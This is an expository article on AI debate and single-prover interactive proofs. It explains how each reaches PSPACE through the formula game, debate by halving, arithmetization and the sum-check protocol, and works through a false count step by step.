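# AI Debate and Single-Prover Interactive Proofs: Two Routes to PSPACE

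## The problem and the terms it needs

AI debate and single-prover interactive proofs are procedures that let a party with little computing power check the claims of a far stronger party it has no reason to trust. In a debate, two strong parties argue opposite sides of a claim and the weak party decides who won. In a single-prover interactive proof, the weak party tests one strong party with random questions. Both come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Since 2018, researchers have also proposed debate as a way to train AI systems.

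A user may need to check an AI system's answer without being able to repeat the long computation behind it. The system may be mistaken or lying, and asking it to show its work helps only if the work is short enough to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the board game Go as an example. When AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, proposes a move, a person cannot judge the move directly without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But the person can have a second copy of AlphaZero play against the first until the game ends, then count the score, which even a novice can do.

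Complexity theorists call the strong party the prover and the weak party the verifier. The verifier is usually called the judge when it is a human or represents one.

### Problems, time and memory

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many possible inputs, such as whether a given number is prime. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵. Doubling n then multiplies the running time by a fixed factor (4 or 32 in these cases), whereas it squares the running time of an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps. P is the class of decision problems that can be solved in polynomial time, and theorists use it as a rough stand-in for the problems that are feasible to solve.

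NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. The decision problem takes a network and a group size as input and asks whether such a group exists. A list of the group's members proves a yes answer, and checking a list of 300 takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. A no answer is harder to support because nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a network contains no such group.

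Irving and colleagues compare complexity classes to tasks in AI training, matching P to tasks that a human can demonstrate and NP to tasks that a human cannot perform but can judge, such as a robot's backflip. At the next level, answers have flaws too subtle for the human to find unaided, and at the level after that, the objections to those answers have hidden flaws too.

The class that corresponds to this regress is PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. PSPACE is very large because a computer can reuse memory but not time. It contains all of NP, since a machine can try every candidate proof in turn, erasing each one before writing down the next. It also contains exact counting. To count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a machine can test each number in turn and keep a running total that fits into 1,000 bits. There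 are about 10³⁰¹ numbers to test, so the machine would never finish in practice, but it would not run out of memory.

Deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of bounded length is also in PSPACE. A machine can explore the tree of possible games one line of play at a time, remembering only the current line and which branches it has finished. Without the bound on length, the problem can be harder. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a retrospective on the theorist Larry Stockmeyer, discusses checkers on an N by N board. (The ordinary board has a fixed size, so one cannot ask how difficulty grows with it.) If the rules cap the number of turns at a polynomial in the size of the board, deciding who wins is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The real rules have no such cap, which puts the problem in a harder group for which theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

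### Quantified Boolean formulas

Theorists seldom reason about PSPACE through checkers. They use quantified Boolean formulas: logical formulas over variables that are each true or false, in which "there exists" or "for all" governs every variable. Take the formula

(x or y) and (not x or not y),

which is true exactly when x and y differ. Now put quantifiers in front of it. "For all x there exists a y such that x and y differ" is true, because whatever x is, one can pick the opposite value for y. "There exists a y such that for all x, x and y differ" is false, because whatever y is, the value of x that equals it is a counterexample. Only the order of the quantifiers has changed. One can read each version as a two-move game, with one player choosing the "there exists" variable to make the formula true and the other choosing the "for all" variable to make it false. Whoever moves second can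 see the first move, and in this example that decides the outcome.

A formula with two variables has four cases, which anyone can check by hand, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ. A machine that goes through them one at a time still needs little memory. Stockmeyer and his advisor Albert Meyer proved that deciding the truth of such formulas is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time procedure can translate any other problem in PSPACE into it. So a method for checking claims about quantified Boolean formulas can also check claims about any other problem in PSPACE.

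Restricting the quantifiers gives smaller classes. Formulas with only "there exists" correspond to NP, where the values that make the formula true serve as the proof. Allowing a fixed number of switches between the two quantifiers gives the levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies between NP and PSPACE.

### The two models

An interactive proof has one prover, with unlimited computing power, and a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. Both know the claim at issue. The verifier sends a question, the prover replies, and after at most polynomially many exchanges the verifier accepts or rejects. Completeness requires that if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with probability above 2/3. Soundness requires that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability below 1/3 whatever the prover does. IP is the class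 of decision problems that have such a protocol.

For example, suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin, swaps them if it lands heads, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and is then right half the time. A false claim therefore passes two rounds with probability 1/4, which is below the limit of 1/3, and twenty rounds with probability less than one in a million. The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention because repeating a protocol and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error as small as one likes.

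A debate has two provers, called debaters. Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it. They take turns making statements, and each sees everything the other has stated. After at most polynomially many statements, a polynomial-time verifier reads the exchange and names the winner. In the basic model, the verifier tosses no coins and asks no questions. The protocol decides a problem if Alice has a strategy that wins against every possible Bob whenever the claim is true, and Bob has a strategy that wins against every possible Alice whenever it is false.

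Completeness in a debate thus depends on Alice alone, who can win with a true claim whatever Bob does. Soundness depends on Bob, because a false claim is guaranteed to lose only if he finds the right attack.

In the version Irving and colleagues propose for people, each debater begins with its own answer, and a human decides who gave the most true, useful information. In their example, about where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point. The debaters bring out the facts that decide this one line of argument, without anyone having to list every consideration for and against each place.

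### History

Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published their theory of alternation in 1981, combining two conference papers from 1976. They studied machines that alternate between steps that accept if some continuation of the computation accepts and steps that accept only if every continuation does. They proved that such machines solve in polynomial time exactly the problems in PSPACE. Fortnow restates the result as a contest in which two players take turns writing down bits and a fixed polynomial-time judge picks the winner, which is essentially a debate. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985, as did László Babai in a somewhat different form. For several years, interactive proofs seemed only slightly more powerful than NP. Then, in December 1989, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a single prover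 can convince a verifier of an exact count, and therefore of any claim in the polynomial hierarchy. Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE the same month, and the resulting theorem, IP = PSPACE, is named after Shamir. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using the two-player game to train AI, with a human as the judge.

### What it means to reach PSPACE

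When theorists say that debate or interactive proofs reach PSPACE, they mean that a weak verifier can check claims about any problem in that class if the provers are capable enough. It does not follow that a real AI system can solve those problems. For example, a debate could settle a dispute over the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in about a thousand rounds, but the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for computing that number would take on the order of 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, so there may be no debater that knows the right answer. They call their comparisons with complexity classes "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Based on the theory, they hope that the limit will be the capacity of the models and our ability to train them, rather than the human's ability to supervise.

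If P and PSPACE were the same class, the theory would lose most of its point, because the verifier could in principle work out every answer alone, though the algorithm might be far too slow to use. P is contained in NP, and NP is contained in PSPACE. Nearly all theorists believe that P is smaller than PSPACE, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it.

This was worth checking again in 2026 because AI systems settled many open questions in the field that year. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) described OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and added that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, in which a computation adds and multiplies numbers instead of manipulating bits. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP*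 (2026), the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, and it remains unknown whether a computer can do exact counting in polynomial time. A proof that it cannot would immediately separate P from PSPACE. A proof that P equals PSPACE would imply that P equals NP, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 3 December that P versus NP was still open.

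Direct comparisons of time with memory also fall well short of separating P from PSPACE. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, starts from Ryan Williams's theorem that any computation taking t steps on a standard model of a computer can be done with about √(t log t) memory. Combined with the long-known fact that more memory allows a computer to solve more problems, this implies that some problems solvable with memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps. A separation would require a problem in PSPACE that takes more steps than n³, n¹⁰ or any other fixed power of n. For computers that toss coins, as the verifier in an interactive proof does, Ben Daniel's own bound is weaker, at about n√(log n) steps.

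The belief that the classes differ therefore rests on judgment, and events in 2026 gave some reason to be less sure of such judgments. Many theorists had accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the standard NP problem of finding values that satisfy a logical formula built from three-part clauses. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms that take time 2 to the power of roughly n/√(log n), as Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) recount in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. That is still far slower than polynomial time. The theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog post that he lowered his odds on P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation and raised them to 96% after the VP result (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking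 wine in my kitchen*). P ≠ PSPACE is at least as likely, because it follows from P ≠ NP. Aaronson thought a proof of P ≠ NP might come within days or might take a year or more, whereas, according to the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that none will appear in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

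## How a debate between two provers decides PSPACE problems

The shortest proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE turns a quantified Boolean formula into a game, called the formula game. Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob claims that it is false. They assign values to the variables in the order of the quantifiers. Alice chooses values for the "there exists" variables, Bob chooses values for the "for all" variables, and both see every choice. When all the variables have values, the verifier drops the quantifiers and evaluates the remaining formula. Alice wins if it is true, and Bob wins if it is false.

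Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)

and put "there exists x1 such that for all x2 there exists x3" in front of it. Alice sets x1 to 1, which makes the first bracket true whatever Bob does with x2. She then sets x3 to 1, which makes the second bracket true, and wins. Now change the last quantifier to "for all", so that Bob chooses both x2 and x3. He sets both to 0. If Alice chose x1 = 0, the first bracket is false, and if she chose x1 = 1, the second one is. Bob therefore wins against either opening, and the formula with this prefix is indeed false.

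### Why the side with the true claim can always win

MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 19* states that the "there exists" player can force a win exactly when the formula is true. We can see why by looking at a game partway through, when some variables have values and the rest still have quantifiers. What remains is a shorter quantified formula, which is itself either true or false.

Suppose the formula is true. If the next quantifier is "there exists", at least one of the two possible values leaves the formula true, and Alice can pick that value. If the next quantifier is "for all", the formula stays true whichever value Bob picks. Alice can therefore keep the formula true until no quantifiers remain and the verifier evaluates it. If the formula is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way, because both values leave it false whenever Alice moves, and at least one does whenever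 he moves.

It follows that exactly one side has a winning strategy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) derives this from De Morgan's laws, the rules of logic for denying a statement with quantifiers. Denying "Alice has a move that wins against every reply" means asserting "for every move of Alice's, Bob has a reply that wins", and the rule extends to any number of moves.

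The verifier needs no randomness because it only evaluates a formula whose variables all have known values. This takes polynomial time, and the same moves always lead to the same verdict. A debater who defends the true claim and plays correctly is therefore certain to win, whereas an interactive proof guarantees the correct verdict only with probability above 2/3. The debaters need no randomness either. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) cites the standard game theory result that when both players see every move, each has an optimal strategy without randomness.

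Alice cannot simply write down her winning strategy for the verifier to check, as a prover does with a proof for a problem in NP, because it would be too long. If a formula has 100 variables and the two kinds of quantifier alternate, Bob chooses 50 of the values, and a complete strategy has to cover all 2⁵⁰ ways he could choose them, which is about a million billion. The debate follows only one of these and takes 100 bits. Irving and colleagues describe this as one path through a tree of possible arguments. The path is evidence about the whole tree only because strong opponents chose it, so a win for Alice against a careless Bob would show very little.

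### From formulas to all of PSPACE

Deciding whether quantified Boolean formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so the verifier can translate a claim about any problem in PSPACE into such a formula and have Alice and Bob play the formula game on it. Irving and colleagues use this translation to prove, in two sentences, that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. Debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can search the whole game, so the problems it can decide are exactly those in PSPACE. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits this equality to Chandra and Stockmeyer's 1976 paper.

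The number of rounds must be able to grow with the length of the question, because a debate with a fixed number of rounds reaches only one level of the polynomial hierarchy. In MIT lecture slides, Sudan (2003) illustrates what a full debate adds with an election whose voters can do only polynomial-time computation. Voters who hear nothing from the candidates can settle questions in P. If the candidates may publish a position paper of limited length, the voters can settle questions in NP. If the candidates debate each other, the voters can settle questions in PSPACE.

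Two provers can also debate through a game that doesn't look like logic, such as the children's game Geography. Players take turns naming places, each of which must begin with the last letter of the one before, and the first player to get stuck loses. MIT OpenCourseWare generalises this to any network of points joined by arrows, where the players trace a path that may not visit a point twice. Deciding who wins is also PSPACE-complete. The proof builds a network in which the early moves choose values for a formula's variables. Bob then moves to a bracket that he says is false, and Alice moves to a variable that she says makes it true. Whoever is wrong ends up with no legal move. In principle, two debaters could settle any claim in PSPACE by playing Geography on a suitable network.

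### Debate by halving

Few people would recognise their question after a translation of this kind. Irving and colleagues also describe debates that work on the question itself, starting with counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtracting that from the total gives her count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits the count for that half in the same way, Bob points again, and after n rounds only one number is left. Alice has by then claimed either that this number is prime or that it is not, and the verifier tests it.

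Until then the verifier does only simple arithmetic, and the primality test takes polynomial time. If Alice's total is correct, she only has to keep telling the truth. Every half Bob can point to will then be correct, and so will the last fact the verifier checks.

The second case is a long simulation of a process, such as a physical system or a running program. The state of the process is short enough to write down, and the verifier can compute any single step. Alice states what the system looks like after 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly a trillion, and halfway through. If her halfway state is wrong, Bob picks the first half. If it is right, the error must lie in the second half, so he picks that. Either way, the remaining stretch starts from a state they agree on and ends in one they dispute. After 40 rounds it is one step long, and the verifier computes that step. Irving and colleagues apply the same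 idea to arguments that seem irreducibly long because each step depends on the one before. A debater can state the conclusion of the first half, and the opponent can choose which half to discuss.

This protocol works only for deterministic processes, because a random process has no single correct halfway state for Bob to compare with Alice's.

The formula game relied on the fact that quantified Boolean formulas capture all of PSPACE, which is also proved by halving a simulation. In *Lecture Notes 7*, Bun (2023) starts with a machine that uses polynomial memory. A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine, consisting of the contents of its memory and its place in the program. If a snapshot fits into m bits, there are at most 2ᵐ of them. A machine that returned to an earlier snapshot would loop forever, so one that halts does so within 2ᵐ steps. Bun also has the machine erase its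 memory before it halts, which leaves exactly one accepting snapshot. The answer is therefore yes exactly when the machine gets from the starting snapshot to the accepting one in at most 2ᵐ steps. Alice names a snapshot in between, and Bob chooses the half in which she must name the next one.

Bun writes each level of this game as "there exists a midpoint such that, for all choices of a half, that half is correct". Because the "for all" ranges over the two halves, the description of a half appears only once. Each level therefore adds an amount proportional to m, and the finished formula has a length of about m². Writing "the first half is correct and the second half is correct" instead would require a separate formula for each half, so the length would double at every level and become exponential. When Alice and Bob play the formula game on Bun's formula, the "for all" variables are Bob's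 choices between left and right.

In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer get the same m² by counting time. There are about m rounds, and writing down a snapshot in each takes about m steps. A machine whose snapshots fit into 1,000 bits could run for up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but a debate about its answer would need only about 1,000 rounds, in which Alice would write about a million bits in total.

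### A debate over a false count

The formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) is small enough that we can follow a whole debate by halving. An assignment of values to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. When x1 is 0, x2 has to be 1 and x3 can be anything, which gives two satisfying assignments. When x1 is 1, x3 has to be 1 and x2 can be anything, which gives two more. The correct count is 4, but Alice claims 5.

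| Round | Alice's claim | How she splits it | True counts | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in all | 2 with x1 = 0, 3 with x1 = 1 | 2 and 2 | x1 = 1 |
| 2 | 3 with x1 = 1 | 1 with x2 = 0, 2 with x2 = 1 | 1 and 1 | x2 = 1 |
| 3 | 2 with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 with x3 = 0, 1 with x3 = 1 | 0 and 1 | x3 = 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that the assignment (1, 1, 0) satisfies the formula. The verifier substitutes these values and finds that the first bracket is true because x1 is 1, but the second is false because x1 is 1 and x3 is 0. The formula therefore evaluates to 0, and the verifier rules against Alice. The verifier has only checked three sums (2 + 3 = 5, 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 1 = 2) and evaluated the formula once. It has not counted the satisfying assignments and still does not know how many there are.

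Alice would also have lost with a different split. Claiming 3 and 2 would have moved the error to the half with x1 = 0, and claiming 4 and 1 would have made both halves false. The only correct split is 2 and 2, and the verifier would have noticed that it does not add up to 5.

Bob, however, could easily have lost by choosing the wrong half in any of the three rounds. The verifier sees every column of the table except the true counts, so it relies on Bob to identify the false half. In the first round, the error was in the half with x1 = 1. If he had chosen x1 = 0, Alice would have been defending a correct count of 2. She could have split it truthfully into 0 for x2 = 0 and 2 for x2 = 1, and kept telling the truth until the verifier checked a true statement and ruled in her favour. Her false total of 5 would then have stood. The same could have happened in the second round, where her count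 of 1 for x2 = 0 was correct, and in the third, where her count of 1 for x3 = 1 was correct.

The first of these choices is the hardest because each half contains four assignments in round 1, but only two in round 2 and one in round 3. In a formula with 100 variables, each half would contain 2⁹⁹ assignments in round 1, and Bob would have to know which of Alice's two counts was wrong before the debate had narrowed the assignments down. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol of Irving and colleagues is for debaters with unlimited computing power, so the theorem can assume that Bob knows this.

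## How a single prover convinces a verifier with random questions

With only one prover, nobody shows the verifier which half of a false count contains the error. The verifier could toss a coin in each round to choose a half, but it would seldom choose a false half every time. In the debate over the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3), Alice's false total of 5 left exactly one half false in each of the three rounds, so coin tosses would have led the verifier to the error with probability 1/8. With 100 variables, the probability could be as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

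Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes a verifier who suspects that at least one of two stated values is wrong but does not know which. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan solved this problem by making the prover state a polynomial from which both values follow. The verifier then tests the polynomial at a random number. If either value is wrong, the polynomial differs from the correct one almost everywhere, so the verifier can find a discrepancy without knowing which value is wrong.

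### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Arithmetization rewrites a logical formula as a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes the product xy, which is 1 only if both are 1. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), because "x or y" is false only when both are false. *IP, PH, and PSPACE* (Beame and Lowd, 2004) applies these rules to one connective at a time until none are left.

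Write X, Y and Z for the numbers that take the place of x1, x2 and x3. The first bracket of the formula becomes 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), or X + Y − XY. The second becomes 1 − X(1 − Z), or 1 − X + XZ. The whole formula is their product:

P(X, Y, Z) = (X + Y − XY)(1 − X + XZ).

P agrees with the formula whenever X, Y and Z are each 0 or 1. For example, at (1, 1, 0), the assignment on which the debate ended, P is 1 × 0 = 0. The sum of P over all eight combinations of 0 and 1 is therefore the number of satisfying assignments, which is 4. P is also defined for other numbers, even though they have no meaning as values of a logical variable. At (2, 3, 5), for instance, P equals −9.

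The verifier keeps P in the form above and substitutes numbers into it, which takes about as long as reading the formula. It does not multiply out the brackets, because that could turn a long formula into exponentially many terms.

The degree of a polynomial in a variable is the highest power of that variable. P has degree 2 in X, which occurs in both brackets, and degree 1 in Y and in Z. As Babai notes, the degree never exceeds the length of the formula, and the proof depends on the degree being low. Two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most d, agree at no more than d numbers. For instance, two different straight lines cross at most once. In general, subtracting one polynomial from the other gives a polynomial of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere. Each number r at which this difference is zero contributes a factor X − r, and more than d such factors would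 push the degree above d.

The verifier needs a finite set from which to pick random numbers. Both parties therefore do all arithmetic modulo a prime p, dividing every result by p and keeping only the remainder. Modulo 101, for example, 169 becomes 68, and so does −33. Working modulo p also keeps the numbers short. The fact about polynomials does not hold if the modulus is not prime. Modulo 8, for instance, X² − 1 has degree 2 but is zero at 1, 3, 5 and 7. For counting, p must also be larger than any possible total, because two totals that differ by a multiple of p would have the same remainder.

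In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), the verifier needs only coin tosses to draw the number. It tosses enough coins to write a number in binary and starts again if the number is too large. For p = 101, seven tosses give a number from 0 to 127, and the verifier discards anything above 100.

### The sum-check protocol

The prover claims that P sums to S over all assignments of 0 and 1 to its n variables. The protocol has one round for each variable, and each round halves the number of terms in the sum. In *The sum-check protocol*, Wu describes each round in three steps.

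1. The prover sends a polynomial g in the current variable alone. If the prover is honest, g is the sum of P over all 0-and-1 values of the later variables, with the earlier variables fixed at the numbers the verifier has already drawn.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of g is within the known limit and that g(0) + g(1) equals the current claim, which in the first round is S. If either check fails, it rejects.
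3. The verifier draws a random number r from 0 to p − 1 and sends it to the prover. The new claim is that the remaining sum equals g(r) when the current variable is r.

After n rounds, every variable has a number and no sums remain. The verifier evaluates P at these numbers and accepts if the result equals the last claim.

If S is correct, a prover that sends the correct polynomials passes every check, whatever random values the verifier draws. Completeness therefore holds with probability 1, which is more than the definition of an interactive proof requires.

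Suppose the current claim is false. If the prover sends the correct polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 add up to the correct sum, which differs from the claim, and the verifier rejects at once. The prover therefore has to send a different polynomial. This agrees with the correct one at no more than d numbers, so the verifier draws one of them with probability at most d/p. If the verifier draws any other number, the new claim is also false, and the same argument applies to the next round. If the claim is still false after the last round, the verifier detects this by computing P itself. A false total can therefore pass only if, in at least one of the n rounds, the verifier draws a number where the two polynomials agree, which happens with probability at most nd/p.

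For a formula with 100 variables and 300 three-part brackets, d is at most 900. With a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the error is below 10⁻²⁵. The sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the verifier reads only 100 polynomials with at most 901 coefficients each.

This argument is short, but published security analyses of more complex protocols built on the same ideas have contained mistakes, one of which made a version of the cryptocurrency Zcash insecure. In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) therefore wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step. They confirmed that the honest prover never fails and that the error is at most n times the degree, divided by the number of values the verifier can draw. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (October 2026) reused their proof in its analysis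 of a larger protocol.

### The false count again

Suppose the prover claims, as Alice did, that (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) has 5 satisfying assignments, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The correct first polynomial is the sum of P over the four combinations of Y and Z. Summing the first bracket over Y gives X + 1, summing the second over Z gives 2 − X, and their product is 2 + X − X². This equals 2 at both X = 0 and X = 1, which is the true count for each half. The prover cannot send this polynomial, because the two values add up to 4, not the claimed 5. It instead sends 2 + 2X − X², which gives 2 at 0 and 3 at 1, the same split Alice used.

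The verifier checks that 2 + 3 = 5 and draws 7. At 7 the prover's polynomial gives 2 + 14 − 49 = −33, which is 68 modulo 101. The correct polynomial gives −40, which is 61 modulo 101. The prover must now defend the false claim that the sum over Y and Z is 68 when X is 7.

| Round | Prover's polynomial | Correct polynomial | Verifier's check (modulo 101) | Number drawn | Claimed value | Correct value |
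|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 2X − X² | 2 + X − X² | 2 + 3 = 5 | X = 7 | 68 | 61 |
| 2 | 73 + 23Y | 66 + 30Y | 73 + 96 = 68 | Y = 10 | 0 | 63 |
| 3 | 15 + 71Z | 15 + 33Z | 15 + 86 = 0 | Z = 4 | 97 | 46 |

The prover passes all three checks, but it ends up claiming that P(7, 10, 4) is 97. The verifier computes (7 + 10 − 70)(1 − 7 + 28), which is −53 × 22 = −1166, or 46 modulo 101, and rejects the claim. It never sees the columns with the correct polynomials and values. It has checked three sums, evaluated three short polynomials at one number each, and evaluated P once. If the prover had claimed the true total of 4 and sent the correct polynomials, it would have arrived at 46 with the same draws, and the verifier would have accepted.

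The false polynomial in the first round can agree with the correct one at no more than two numbers, because the degree in X is 2. In each of the other two rounds, it can agree at no more than one number. The chance of escape is therefore at most 2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 4/101, or about 4%. With the total degree of P, the general formula of Garvía Bosshard and colleagues gives a looser limit of 12/101. The total degree is 4 because multiplying out the brackets produces the term X²YZ.

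The prover in the table could have had a slightly better chance of fooling the verifier. Its first polynomial agrees with the correct one only at 0. It could have sent 2 + 3X − 2X², which also passes the check and agrees with the correct polynomial at both 0 and 2. If the verifier had then drawn either number, the next claim would have been true, and the prover could have been honest from then on. But no choice of polynomials can raise the chance of fooling the verifier above 4/101, and a larger prime lowers that limit, to about 4 in a million for a prime near one million.

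The verifier must not reveal its random number before it receives the prover's polynomial. If the prover had known that the number would be 7, it could have sent 88 + 32X − X². At 0 and 1 this gives 88 and 18, which add up to 5 modulo 101, and at 7 it gives the correct value, 61. Once the prover has sent its polynomial, the number can be public. The verifier draws each number only then, so it has no secrets to keep, unlike the colour-blind verifier with the two balls, which had to hide whether it had swapped them.

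The limit on the degree matters just as much. A polynomial of degree 100 can take any values at the 101 numbers from 0 to 100. Without a limit, the prover could send a polynomial that is correct everywhere except at 1, where it gives 3 instead of 2. That polynomial would pass the check, and the next claim would be true for 100 of the 101 numbers the verifier might draw.

### The first version, with permanents

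Lund and colleagues began with the permanent, a number computed from a square table. Suppose the rows represent N boys, the columns represent N girls, and each entry is 1 if that boy and girl are willing to pair up and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to pair everybody off. The permanent of a large table is a weighted sum of the permanents of N tables that are one row and one column smaller. So if the prover states a false value for the large table, it must also state a false value for at least one smaller table, or the verifier will find that the weighted sum doesn't match.

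The verifier then merges the smaller tables, two at a time. For tables C and D, it considers C + x(D − C), which is C when x is 0 and D when x is 1. The permanent of this mixture is a polynomial in x whose degree is at most the size of the table. The prover states the polynomial and the verifier draws a random x, which replaces the two claims about C and D with one claim about a single mixed table. If either original claim was false, the new one almost certainly is too. Repeating this eventually leaves a table with one entry, whose permanent is the entry itself. The chance of error is below N³/p, where p is a prime larger than N! (the product of the numbers from 1 to N), so for ten boys and ten girls it is less than 1 in 3,600.

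Computing permanents is as hard as any exact counting problem. Seinosuke Toda had just shown that a machine with access to exact counts can decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so the protocol covered the whole hierarchy. According to Babai, people saw immediately that they could also apply the protocol directly to formulas, which gives the sum-check protocol above. He estimates that at least a dozen people then tried to extend it to PSPACE, knowing that the first to announce a proof by e-mail would end the race. Shamir announced his on 26 December, 13 days after Lund and colleagues sent out their result.

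### Quantifiers and the growth of the degree

To cover PSPACE, the protocol has to handle quantified Boolean formulas. Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) treats "for all x" as an "and" over the two possible values of x. If P is the polynomial for the rest of the formula, "for all x" becomes P(0) × P(1). "There exists x" is an "or", so it becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). A complete formula evaluates to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The rounds go as before, except that the verifier combines g(0) and g(1) by the quantifier's rule instead of adding them.

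Take the example formula with "there exists x1 such that for all x2 there exists x3" in front. Working outwards from x3 and then x2 leaves the polynomial

X³ − 2X² + 2X,

which is 0 at X = 0 and 1 at X = 1. In the formula game, likewise, Alice loses against a good opponent if she opens with x1 = 0 and can win if she opens with x1 = 1. The outermost quantifier turns the two values into 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, so the formula is true.

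In this small example, the degree in X has risen from 2 to 3. In general it can double with every quantifier, because P(0) and P(1) may both contain all the other variables, and multiplying them adds their degrees. Katz calculates that for n variables and m three-part brackets, the degree could reach 2ⁿ × 3m. An honest prover would then have to send a polynomial too long for the verifier to read, so the method would fail even for true claims.

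Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* (2006) gives an example in which the degree grows exponentially. It uses the simpler rules of Shamir's original proof, with x + y for "or" and P(0) + P(1) for "there exists", and any positive result counted as true. If the formula is "x1 or x2 or ... or xk", with "for all" in front of each variable, the first polynomial the prover must send is a product of 2ᵏ⁻¹ factors, each of which is X plus some number. With 41 variables, its degree is about a trillion.

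### Keeping the degree low

Shamir's solution was to restrict the formulas. He called a formula simple if no more than one "for all" stands between a variable's own quantifier and any place where the variable occurs. SLMath's *IP for PSPACE* (2023), a worksheet on this proof, gives a formula that is not simple:

there exists x1 such that for all x2, (x1 or x2) and for all x3, (x1 or x3).

The second x1 comes after two "for all" quantifiers. The fix is to introduce a copy of x1 after the first "for all", require that the copy equal x1, and use the copy from there on. The copy's quantifier is a "there exists", which under Shamir's rules adds polynomials and does not raise their degree. Doing this for every variable at every "for all" makes any formula simple, and according to Babai the new formula's length is at most about the square of the original's. Each variable then passes through only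 one product, so its degree can double only once. Mittmann bounds the degree by twice the length of the simple formula.

A second difficulty with Shamir's rules is that the value of a true formula can be enormous. Mittmann gives an example with k variables whose value is 2 to the power 2ᵏ⁻¹, which has about 330 billion digits when k is 41. The prover therefore chooses a prime that does not divide the value, and both parties work modulo this prime. Mittmann shows that a formula of length n always has a suitable prime between 2ⁿ and 2³ⁿ. A dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing the prime, because the value of a false formula is 0 and stays 0 modulo every prime.

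Alexander Shen found a simpler method, which most later accounts follow. The polynomial only has to be right when its variables are 0 or 1, and for these two numbers X², X³ and all higher powers equal X. One can therefore replace each power of X by X itself. The polynomial X³ − 2X² + 2X becomes X − 2X + 2X, which is just X, and it still gives 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. For any polynomial g, the reduced version is

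(1 − X) × g(0) + X × g(1),

the straight line through its values at 0 and 1. Shen inserts such reductions between the quantifiers, one for each variable that is still in play.

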